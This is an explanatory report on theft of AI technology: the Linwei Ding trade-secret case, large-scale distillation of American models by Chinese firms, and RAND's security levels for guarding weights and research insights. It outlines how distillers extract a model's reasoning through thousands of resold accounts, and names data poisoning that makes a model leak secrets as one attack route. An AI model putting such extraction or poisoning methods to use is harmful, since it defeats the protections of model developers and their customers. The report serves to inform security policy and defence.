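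Economic espionage does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that none had, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that the benefit to the government could be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and that the thief need not have handed anything over.

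Prosecutors relied on what Ding wrote in late 2023, when he quoted Chinese AI policy to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach international standards in computing power. A Zhisuan memo proposed selling services to government agencies and universities. At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom AI chips. Chhabria had warned before the trial that Ding might only have wanted to profit from an opportunity China offered.

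### The verdict and the missing link

The defence argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the defence also said that a large number of Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents, and that nothing showed Ding had sold them. Google had limited the files to people whose work related to them, but at a company of its size that could still be many people.

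On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each offence for each category of documents. The next day, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state dated from the autumn of 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing in June that he could not infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

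Prosecutors replied that a jury could find Ding had planned from the start to work with the Chinese state. They also argued that his download in December 2023, when he was already courting the state, was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August and upheld the theft convictions. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial had suggested Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

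Prosecutors might have got further if they had charged the December download as a separate theft. They would still have had to show that selling services to public bodies amounted to an intent to benefit the state. Chhabria had allowed that theory to go to trial but seemed much less convinced by it afterwards. The case established that Ding stole secrets, but not that Chinese intelligence recruited him or even knew of him. The Chinese government's known role was to advertise money and status for people who brought technology home, and such offers can attract stolen knowledge even if no official asks for it.

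Even state ownership of the defendant does not guarantee a conviction. A judge in the same district acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, of economic espionage and gave no detailed reasons in her written order, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. But prosecutors have won other economic espionage cases. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced* reports that a man named Zhang was sentenced for economic espionage involving secrets from the American chip company Avago, some of which he had used in patents in his own name.

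### A year in prison, less a day

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. A headline in March had described Ding as already sentenced, but he was then still awaiting the judge's rulings on his conviction.

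Prosecutors had asked for a sentence of nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence wanted three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, and Chhabria thought it was too low. The federal guidelines base the range for theft largely on financial loss, so a range this low suggests that the court did not find a large, provable loss.

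At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In August, however, he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Perhaps he meant that Ding copied methodically but had no clear plan for what he took.

Chhabria had also said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. They had prosecuted another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, in a case that involved no foreign government. Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project and later became an executive at Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months, 50% longer than Ding's sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*. That case doesn't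 settle whether Ding's nationality influenced prosecutors' decision to add espionage charges eleven months after first charging him with theft.

The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is also appealing his conviction.

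On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors say that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving an affiliate of the firm 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true, because the FBI searched Ding's home less than seven weeks later, possibly before any money arrived. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

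### The thieves nobody has caught

One conviction is very weak evidence of how many insiders are stealing. Hypothetically, one caught thief would suggest about two in total if companies caught half of all thieves, but about a hundred if they caught one in a hundred.

Google caught Ding after he made three mistakes that a trained agent would probably have avoided. He stored the files in Google's own cloud service, uploaded more from China after months of escaping notice, and pitched his company to investors while still working for Google. He could also have taken only a short description of one valuable method, which would have left much less for a monitoring system to find.

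If a careless amateur could go undetected for 19 months, a careful professional could plausibly last longer. This inference is based only on Google's defences in 2022 and 2023, which may have improved since. Google was also able to trace the old uploads from its logs within days once it had a reason to look. An insider who avoided suspicion by keeping his job and starting no company might have stayed hidden much longer, as several of the atomic spies did.

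## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A company can distil a rival's model just by becoming a customer of that rival, whereas Ding could copy Google's documents because he worked there. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, the White House and three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale and against the rules. They had good evidence that this was happening, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped the Chinese companies.

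### From questions to a trained model

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for recognising images and speech (Helen Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). It trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible answer. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, a 25% chance of showing a lynx and almost no chance of showing a truck. The student can learn more from these probabilities than from the label "cat" alone, because they also show that cats look more like lynxes than trucks. Developers still distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash.

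Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a rival can't copy a commercial language model in quite this way, because the provider returns only the text and not the probabilities behind it. The student model has to learn from finished answers instead.

Engineers first choose the questions. If they want a model that can repair software, they might gather thousands of faulty programs, each with an instruction to fix it. Writing as natolambert, in *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that getting good questions is now often the hardest part. The engineers send the questions to the teacher, save its answers and throw out the bad ones. They then train the student to predict the saved answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which means minimising this quantity:

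**loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]**

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student assigns the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on far less text of much higher quality.

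The best text to train on includes the teacher's reasoning. Recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and most American companies hide it from customers, partly to stop rivals from training on it. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to learn from. Distillers therefore try to get the model to reveal its reasoning, or ask it to reconstruct the steps behind an answer it has already given. A reconstruction may differ from the real reasoning, but a student model can still learn useful methods from it.

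*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two other uses of the stronger model. A developer can have it remove errors and duplicates from training data, or grade the student model's own attempts at a problem. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student learns from the stronger model's assessments without copying its wording.

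In all these cases, the student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour on the tasks the engineers sampled and on similar ones. The engineers do not get the teacher's weights, its developer's training method or the skill of running thousands of chips together. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development, but nobody can use it to steal a model wholesale.

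The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher, but not always. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, reports experiments in which some students outperformed their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

### Who accused whom

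Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled American models began with its V3 model in December 2024 and grew after it released R1 the next month. OpenAI gave no details when Fortune (2025) asked what evidence it had.

In a memo sent to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote a more specific charge that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. But in a passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, OpenAI wrote only of evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil its models. Evidence of attempts does not show that DeepSeek had trained a particular model on the results.

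Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account from any company. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skills in coding and using software tools. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had it grade answers and asked it for inoffensive ways to handle questions the Chinese government censors.

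Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to CNAS, these resellers also serve many ordinary Chinese customers who just want to use an American model.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make mistaken identity unlikely, but Anthropic published no logs, so outsiders can't check how well it separated distillation from other traffic passing through the same resellers.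 Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it sells Claude and used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but did not identify who was behind it.

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He named no companies, but TechRadar reports that the State Department did so soon afterwards, in a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model.

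In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. The advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated any of this.

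The agencies listed the models that each company had targeted. According to SecureWorld, DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1 and drew on Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But of the models listed for DeepSeek, only some versions of GPT-4 existed when it first released V3 and R1. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The models that came out after R1 could have helped only with later versions of V3 and R1 or with later DeepSeek models.

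### How much text is that?

Lambert estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for long coding sessions. The agencies described billions of tokens across millions of exchanges for all six companies, which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, though their description may be loose. The table applies both assumptions to Anthropic's counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
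|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130–325 billion |
| All three | 16.6 million | 17 billion | 166–414 billion |

These volumes are small beside a pretraining corpus. If a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, a round figure for scale, the three companies together collected between 0.2% and 4% of that amount. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3, and Lambert says that ten times as many would be very reasonable. On his assumption about tokens per exchange, MiniMax alone collected between 6 and 16 times as many tokens as the Olmo 3 set contains, but at 1,000 tokens per exchange, the three companies together collected slightly fewer than that set contains.

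DeepSeek's share is small under either assumption, at most about 60% of the size of R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert thinks it was probably an experiment by a small team. CNAS, citing an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the fine-tuning set, writes that even one-third of the three companies' total would exceed it "by orders of magnitude", but the companies did not take equal shares.

All these figures leave out undetected campaigns and those against other American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude. But not every token is useful. A customer's software often resends the whole conversation with each new request, so the same text may appear many times, and engineers discard much of the rest.

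At these volumes and an assumed average price of $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost roughly $56,000 at most, and MiniMax's roughly $2 million to $5 million on Lambert's assumption. Resellers charge much less than the official price.

The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. If they meant what DeepSeek paid for that data, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens at $15 per million to double the figure, roughly 100 times the most it is likely to have taken from Claude in the campaign Anthropic described. Their criticism is stronger if they meant the research that American companies had already paid for.

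### How much does it explain?

The three agencies made the strongest claim, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. Yusuf Mahmood had told a House hearing in April that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1.

Toner gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a different view on 22 April. She is interim head of CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that this was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely. Several other causes, some legitimate and some not, mattered at least as much, she said. She called Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and said it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that China's advances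 rest solely on theft.

She also listed thefts that involved no distillation, including the 2023 break-in at OpenAI and Ding's copying at Google. Two weeks before she spoke, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Someone who wants good training examples can get them by breaking into a supplier or by questioning a model.

Toner testified more than four months before the advisory, so the agencies may have known things that she did not. But the published accounts of the advisory describe only which models the companies queried and which skills they were after, not how much their own models improved. Those details are good evidence of intent and effort, but they do not establish that distillation was the core of what the companies did.

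CNAS tries to infer the benefit of distillation from the effort companies put into it. Its researchers argue that capable companies in a very competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" by distilling models if it did not help them. They cite a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. They also note that China has fewer firms selling expert-made training data, so its developers may depend more on American models.

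The argument from effort is somewhat persuasive for MiniMax, which may have spent millions of dollars, but much less so for DeepSeek, because a company will readily spend $56,000 on an experiment that may fail.

Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model nor its data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to CNAS, the research group Epoch AI ran limited tests on publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. Those tests show that distillation can work, but not how much it contributed to R1 or Kimi K3.

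Other experience suggests that the gains aren't automatic. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Olmo and OpenThoughts, two leading open projects in this area, struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often did best with a smaller one. A company with millions of Claude's answers would therefore still need to do research to learn how to train on them well.

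Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS notes that distillation would produce this pattern, because coding skill may be easier to extract, but so would spending scarce resources on skills that customers pay for.

Lambert's best argument is that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributes much more to a model's final performance than it once did. In this stage, the student attempts problems itself and learns from its own successes and failures. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and another model's answers can't replace them. He thinks distillation is still very useful when a developer enters a field where it has little of its own to build on. Lambert helps build open models that use other models' answers as training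 data, so he has some interest in the practice staying acceptable, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

CNAS's account of training gives the best reason to think Lambert may underrate distillation. A student model that starts reinforcement learning with better examples can solve more of the problems, so it earns more rewards and learns more from the same chips. Even a small amount of copied reasoning could therefore have a large effect on the finished model. Distillation also saves computing directly, because American servers generate the answers. Lambert agrees that it saves computing, and calls it a far easier way to get more than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

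The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for more than two weeks in June because of the Commerce Department's order. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, and both claims could be true if Moonshot added a little Fable data late in training.

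It seems most likely that distillation helps a follower start quickly where it is behind, and that its importance varies widely between companies. Interconnected, a blog on Chinese technology, argues that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large firms with plenty of their own data. In the effective-lead formula, D for a distilled skill ends soon after the model goes on sale, within a day in MiniMax's case. Most of the remaining delay is A, the time the rival needs to train a good student model, which still depends on chips and engineers.

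### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

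These statements reject the accusation without answering its details. A stronger defence is that everyone does it. Lambert presents much of this argument from the American side. University researchers and open-model developers in the United States have trained on the answers of commercial models for years, although the terms of service forbade using those answers to build competing products. They used to worry a good deal about breaking these terms, but as far as he knows, no company took action against any of the smaller groups. Fortune (2026) also questioned where misuse ends and standard industry practice begins.

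American companies are also easy to accuse of a double standard, because they scraped much of their own training text from the internet and now object when others train on their models' output. American developers can also read the papers and download the open-weight models that many Chinese companies publish.

The comparison is fair on the principle but weaker on conduct. Openly buying access and then breaking a rule about using the answers is different from using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach a service the seller has closed to your country. Toner adds that people largely regard academic distillation as legitimate because the researchers are not trying to build commercial rivals.

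### Is breaking the terms of service theft?

Toner describes the American companies' complaint as one of "contractual violation". Anthropic likewise wrote that the exchanges broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, whereas Fortune reported that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law". A company can close a customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but such a breach is not by itself theft.

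Toner notes that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat it as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. A model's hidden chain of thought would probably be the best candidate for a secret, since its developer deliberately keeps it from customers. Ordinary answers are a poor candidate because the developer sells them to anyone who pays.

Legally, the accounts used to query a model may matter more than the answers copied from it. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and unauthorised access to a computer, and that selling them may also be a crime. A prosecutor could bring such a case without proving that anyone had stolen a secret, but it would still be hard to bring against people in China, or against resellers who can close one company and open another. Calling distillation "theft" is therefore more a political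 description than a legal one, at least until a court rules otherwise.

### Making it harder

Companies first look for suspicious patterns of use, such as hundreds of linked accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical questions about analysing data. Any one of those questions would look harmless. Anthropic built software to recognise such traffic and tightened its checks on accounts for universities, security researchers and start-ups, account types that distillers had often abused. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning.

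All of these defences can also catch honest customers. A company that is testing a model or has a lot of routine work also sends many similar requests. Some traffic never reaches the developer, because cloud companies resell its models and promise their customers privacy. Amazon's cloud business, for example, guarantees that it will not share users' questions or the model's answers with the developer.

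In the September advisory, the agencies went further and recommended that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, with shallower reasoning or a different style. This could spoil the training data without prompting the distiller to change accounts. But The Next Web points out that legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. The agencies wanted companies to tell genuine safety researchers about such changes, which assumes that companies can identify those researchers.

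A company could also stop selling direct access to its best model and offer it only inside its own products. This would lengthen D in the effective-lead formula. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will risk this soon, because it would mean giving up an important business. According to Interconnected, holding back models such as Mythos would change little, since some Chinese laboratories don't need distillation.

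American companies could detect campaigns sooner by sharing information, because each sees only its own part of the traffic. Some do so through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. Toner, CNAS and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* all ask the Justice Department for guidance that would allow such cooperation. In his memo, Kratsios promised that the government would help companies coordinate and share its intelligence with them, but The Next Web notes that the memo is a statement of policy, not binding law.

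The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, after which it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had carried out these campaigns and whoever had supplied their accounts. The government would then publish a list of them. Officials would have to decide whether to put the companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security defends this discretion as a bargaining tool, because a president could offer to withhold sanctions if the campaigns stopped.

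Toner warned the senators against measures aimed only at distillation, because they might make American products harder to sell or divert staff from watching for cyberattacks. The Entity List might also restrict less than it appears to. CNAS pointed out on 2 June that the Commerce Department did not treat access to a model over the internet as an export, so an American company might lawfully go on letting a listed company query its model. Ten days later, the department treated such access as an export in its order to Anthropic, but it withdrew the order before the end of the month.

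## Can AI companies keep out a state? RAND's security levels

Distillation exploits a service that AI companies sell to the public. A government that wants the weights or unpublished methods behind that service has to break in or find an insider who will take them. RAND has published two frameworks for judging how well a company could resist such theft, one in 2024 for weights and one in 2026, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for algorithmic insights. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly rank too low on the 2024 scale to stop even a routine operation by a major intelligence service.

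### Five classes of attacker

Both frameworks define five classes of attacker by how many people can work on one operation, for how long and with how much money. A company has reached level 3, for example, if its defences would probably defeat attackers of class 3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | What the level adds to protect insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests; software that watches key computers for break-ins |
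| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted disks; security training |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments; screening and monitoring of staff; no personal devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; rules on travel and relationships |
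| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation; staff with clearances; no remote work |

The levels are cumulative, and each insight level also includes all the measures that RAND's weight framework requires at the same level. Protecting insights requires protecting the weights because a thief with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

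Class 3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers. A researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang, but already works inside the company. RAND groups them because stopping either costs about the same. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files for 11 months, falls in this class.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than the budgets suggest, because a state can also tap communication networks and give its agents legal cover. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year. Even level 4 may be too low for a frontier model, since a government could make stealing one a top priority. RAND describes level 5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these top-priority operations.

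These ratings rest on expert judgment. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a known type of weakness in a model's software, while the most capable state has a more than 80% chance. For the insight framework, 20 specialists judged which routes each class of attacker could use and which defences would work. The researchers then adjusted the levels where attack and defence seemed out of balance. Nobody tested the finished levels against real intelligence services, and RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard.

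### Guarding a file

Weights are the easier of the two to protect because they are a file. In 2024 RAND advised companies to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, pay outsiders to attempt break-ins, and use confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. RAND found that none of its priority measures were widely used, but thought companies could adopt all of them within a year.

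Anthropic has since adopted several measures of this kind. In May 2025 it announced that two people must authorise sensitive actions and that it limits how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit relies on model files being large. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy out a two-terabyte model, which would give the company time to notice. But a two-page description of a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second.

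By August 2026 Anthropic listed ten such controls, including a list of the only programs allowed to run and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company blacked out caveats to six of the ten, presumably to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

Whatever security controls a company uses, it cannot sell access to a model while keeping the weights completely cut off from the outside world. The servers that run the model must answer millions of requests, and they are often in data centres that belong to other firms. Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

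### Guarding an idea

RAND's 2024 report listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carried these over and added six:

- drawing employees into revealing talk
- approaching people who have left the company
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later helps to leak secrets

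Only the last of these requires the attacker to tamper with a model. The rest work because people can see, remember and repeat an idea.

At level 2 of the weight framework, a company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many routes for theft. Insights have no equivalent rule, because locking up the code for a training recipe doesn't stop people from revealing the recipe in conversation. How serious this problem is depends largely on an insight's size and the number of people who need it, two of the six properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe insights.

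AI tools make secrets harder to keep. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secret to an engineer on another team who asked an innocent question. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn (2026) argued that companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can do more of the work. Knowledge that once existed only in the minds of experienced engineers then becomes text that a hacker can copy. If he is right, tacit knowledge will protect AI companies less than it used to protect chip makers, whose rivals could steal a blueprint and still not know how to keep the machine running.

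### Why RAND puts compartments first

A company can't close every route by which information leaks, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose limiting how much can leak through any one of them. Their main measure is compartmentalization, which Groves also used in the Manhattan Project.

At level 2, compartmentalization is an informal habit of sharing sensitive information only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the company formally defines each compartment, gives it a codeword, lists who may enter and has the login system enforce the list. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company buys equipment for them through separate suppliers so that one compromised supplier does not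 expose them all.

OpenAI has used a version of this since the summer of 2024. Staff call it "information tenting", according to Babel's Ukrainian account of a Financial Times report. Employees working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection and blocked every outside connection that it had not specifically approved. The last two measures resemble parts of RAND's higher levels, but a few strong measures are not enough to reach a level, because an attacker can choose a route they don't cover.

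Compartments work well against a thief who wants a whole system, because a planted employee at a level 4 company should be able to learn only one set of secrets. Compartments protect less well against the loss of a single important idea, because everyone in that idea's compartment knows it. They also suit machinists better than theorists, as people on Groves's project found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the ban on belonging to two top compartments is particularly hard for AI research, where people often have to combine results from several areas.

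### What levels 4 and 5 ask of people

A state's spying capabilities justify the measures at levels 4 and 5, which would otherwise seem excessive for a software company. Computers and cables give off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker may be able to turn back into data, so the company lines rooms with metal shielding. Speech makes window panes vibrate, so the company plays noise into the glass to mask conversations. A hostile intelligence service may have tampered with equipment before delivery, so an independent party has to check the hardware supply chain.

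Securing staff matters as much as securing buildings. A level 4 company would restrict foreign travel, because another government can search an employee's laptop or approach the employee in private. It would ask employees to report relationships, review their publications and social media, and allow remote work only from approved fixed locations. It would also require employees to take holidays, because a hidden arrangement may come to light while the person running it is away.

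Compartments limit what a planted employee can take but don't identify him. At level 5, the company therefore shares its most sensitive insights only with people who have a security clearance or something equivalent. A company can't do this vetting alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call even such vetting an imperfect defence. They also want all work on these insights done at approved sites, possibly with living quarters for staff.

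The twenty experts disagreed about how much of this is worth doing. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing justified their cost, while most of those from the intelligence services thought them essential against a state. The intelligence experts may know better what spies do, or each group may just favor what it is used to. Whether they stressed the need for strong security or its cost, the experts mostly accepted that it was both necessary and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

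### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both companies at or just below level 3. The report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah.

Two anonymous sources are thin evidence, but others had reached much the same view. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 blog post by attacksurfaceai, put the leading companies at roughly level 3, while noting that Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps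 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

The best evidence is Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the report says the company designed its protection against criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, out of scope, and adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, including a senior member of the research team, so a company that does not claim to stop sophisticated ones is arguably just short of that level. The report therefore fits the rating that the newspaper reported almost four months later, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI has made no comparable public statement.

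Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic called protection against states a national security matter that needs more investment and government help, and OpenAI said it protects its models with many layers of defence, including AI tools. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules on using its development computers, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

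Anthropic's stated goal is stronger security than it currently has. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of the policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous models, recommends RAND's security level 4 for the whole industry.

All these ratings either concern weights or do not distinguish between weights and insights. The companies are unlikely to guard their insights better, since protecting insights requires everything that protecting weights does, and more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on insights.

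### What hackers are known to have taken

China has a long record of hacking American companies. Lohn's examples include Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from large technology firms in 2009, and the theft of personal data on about half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi reached an understanding meant to end hacking for commercial gain. Lohn says he now hears less optimism that China will hold back.

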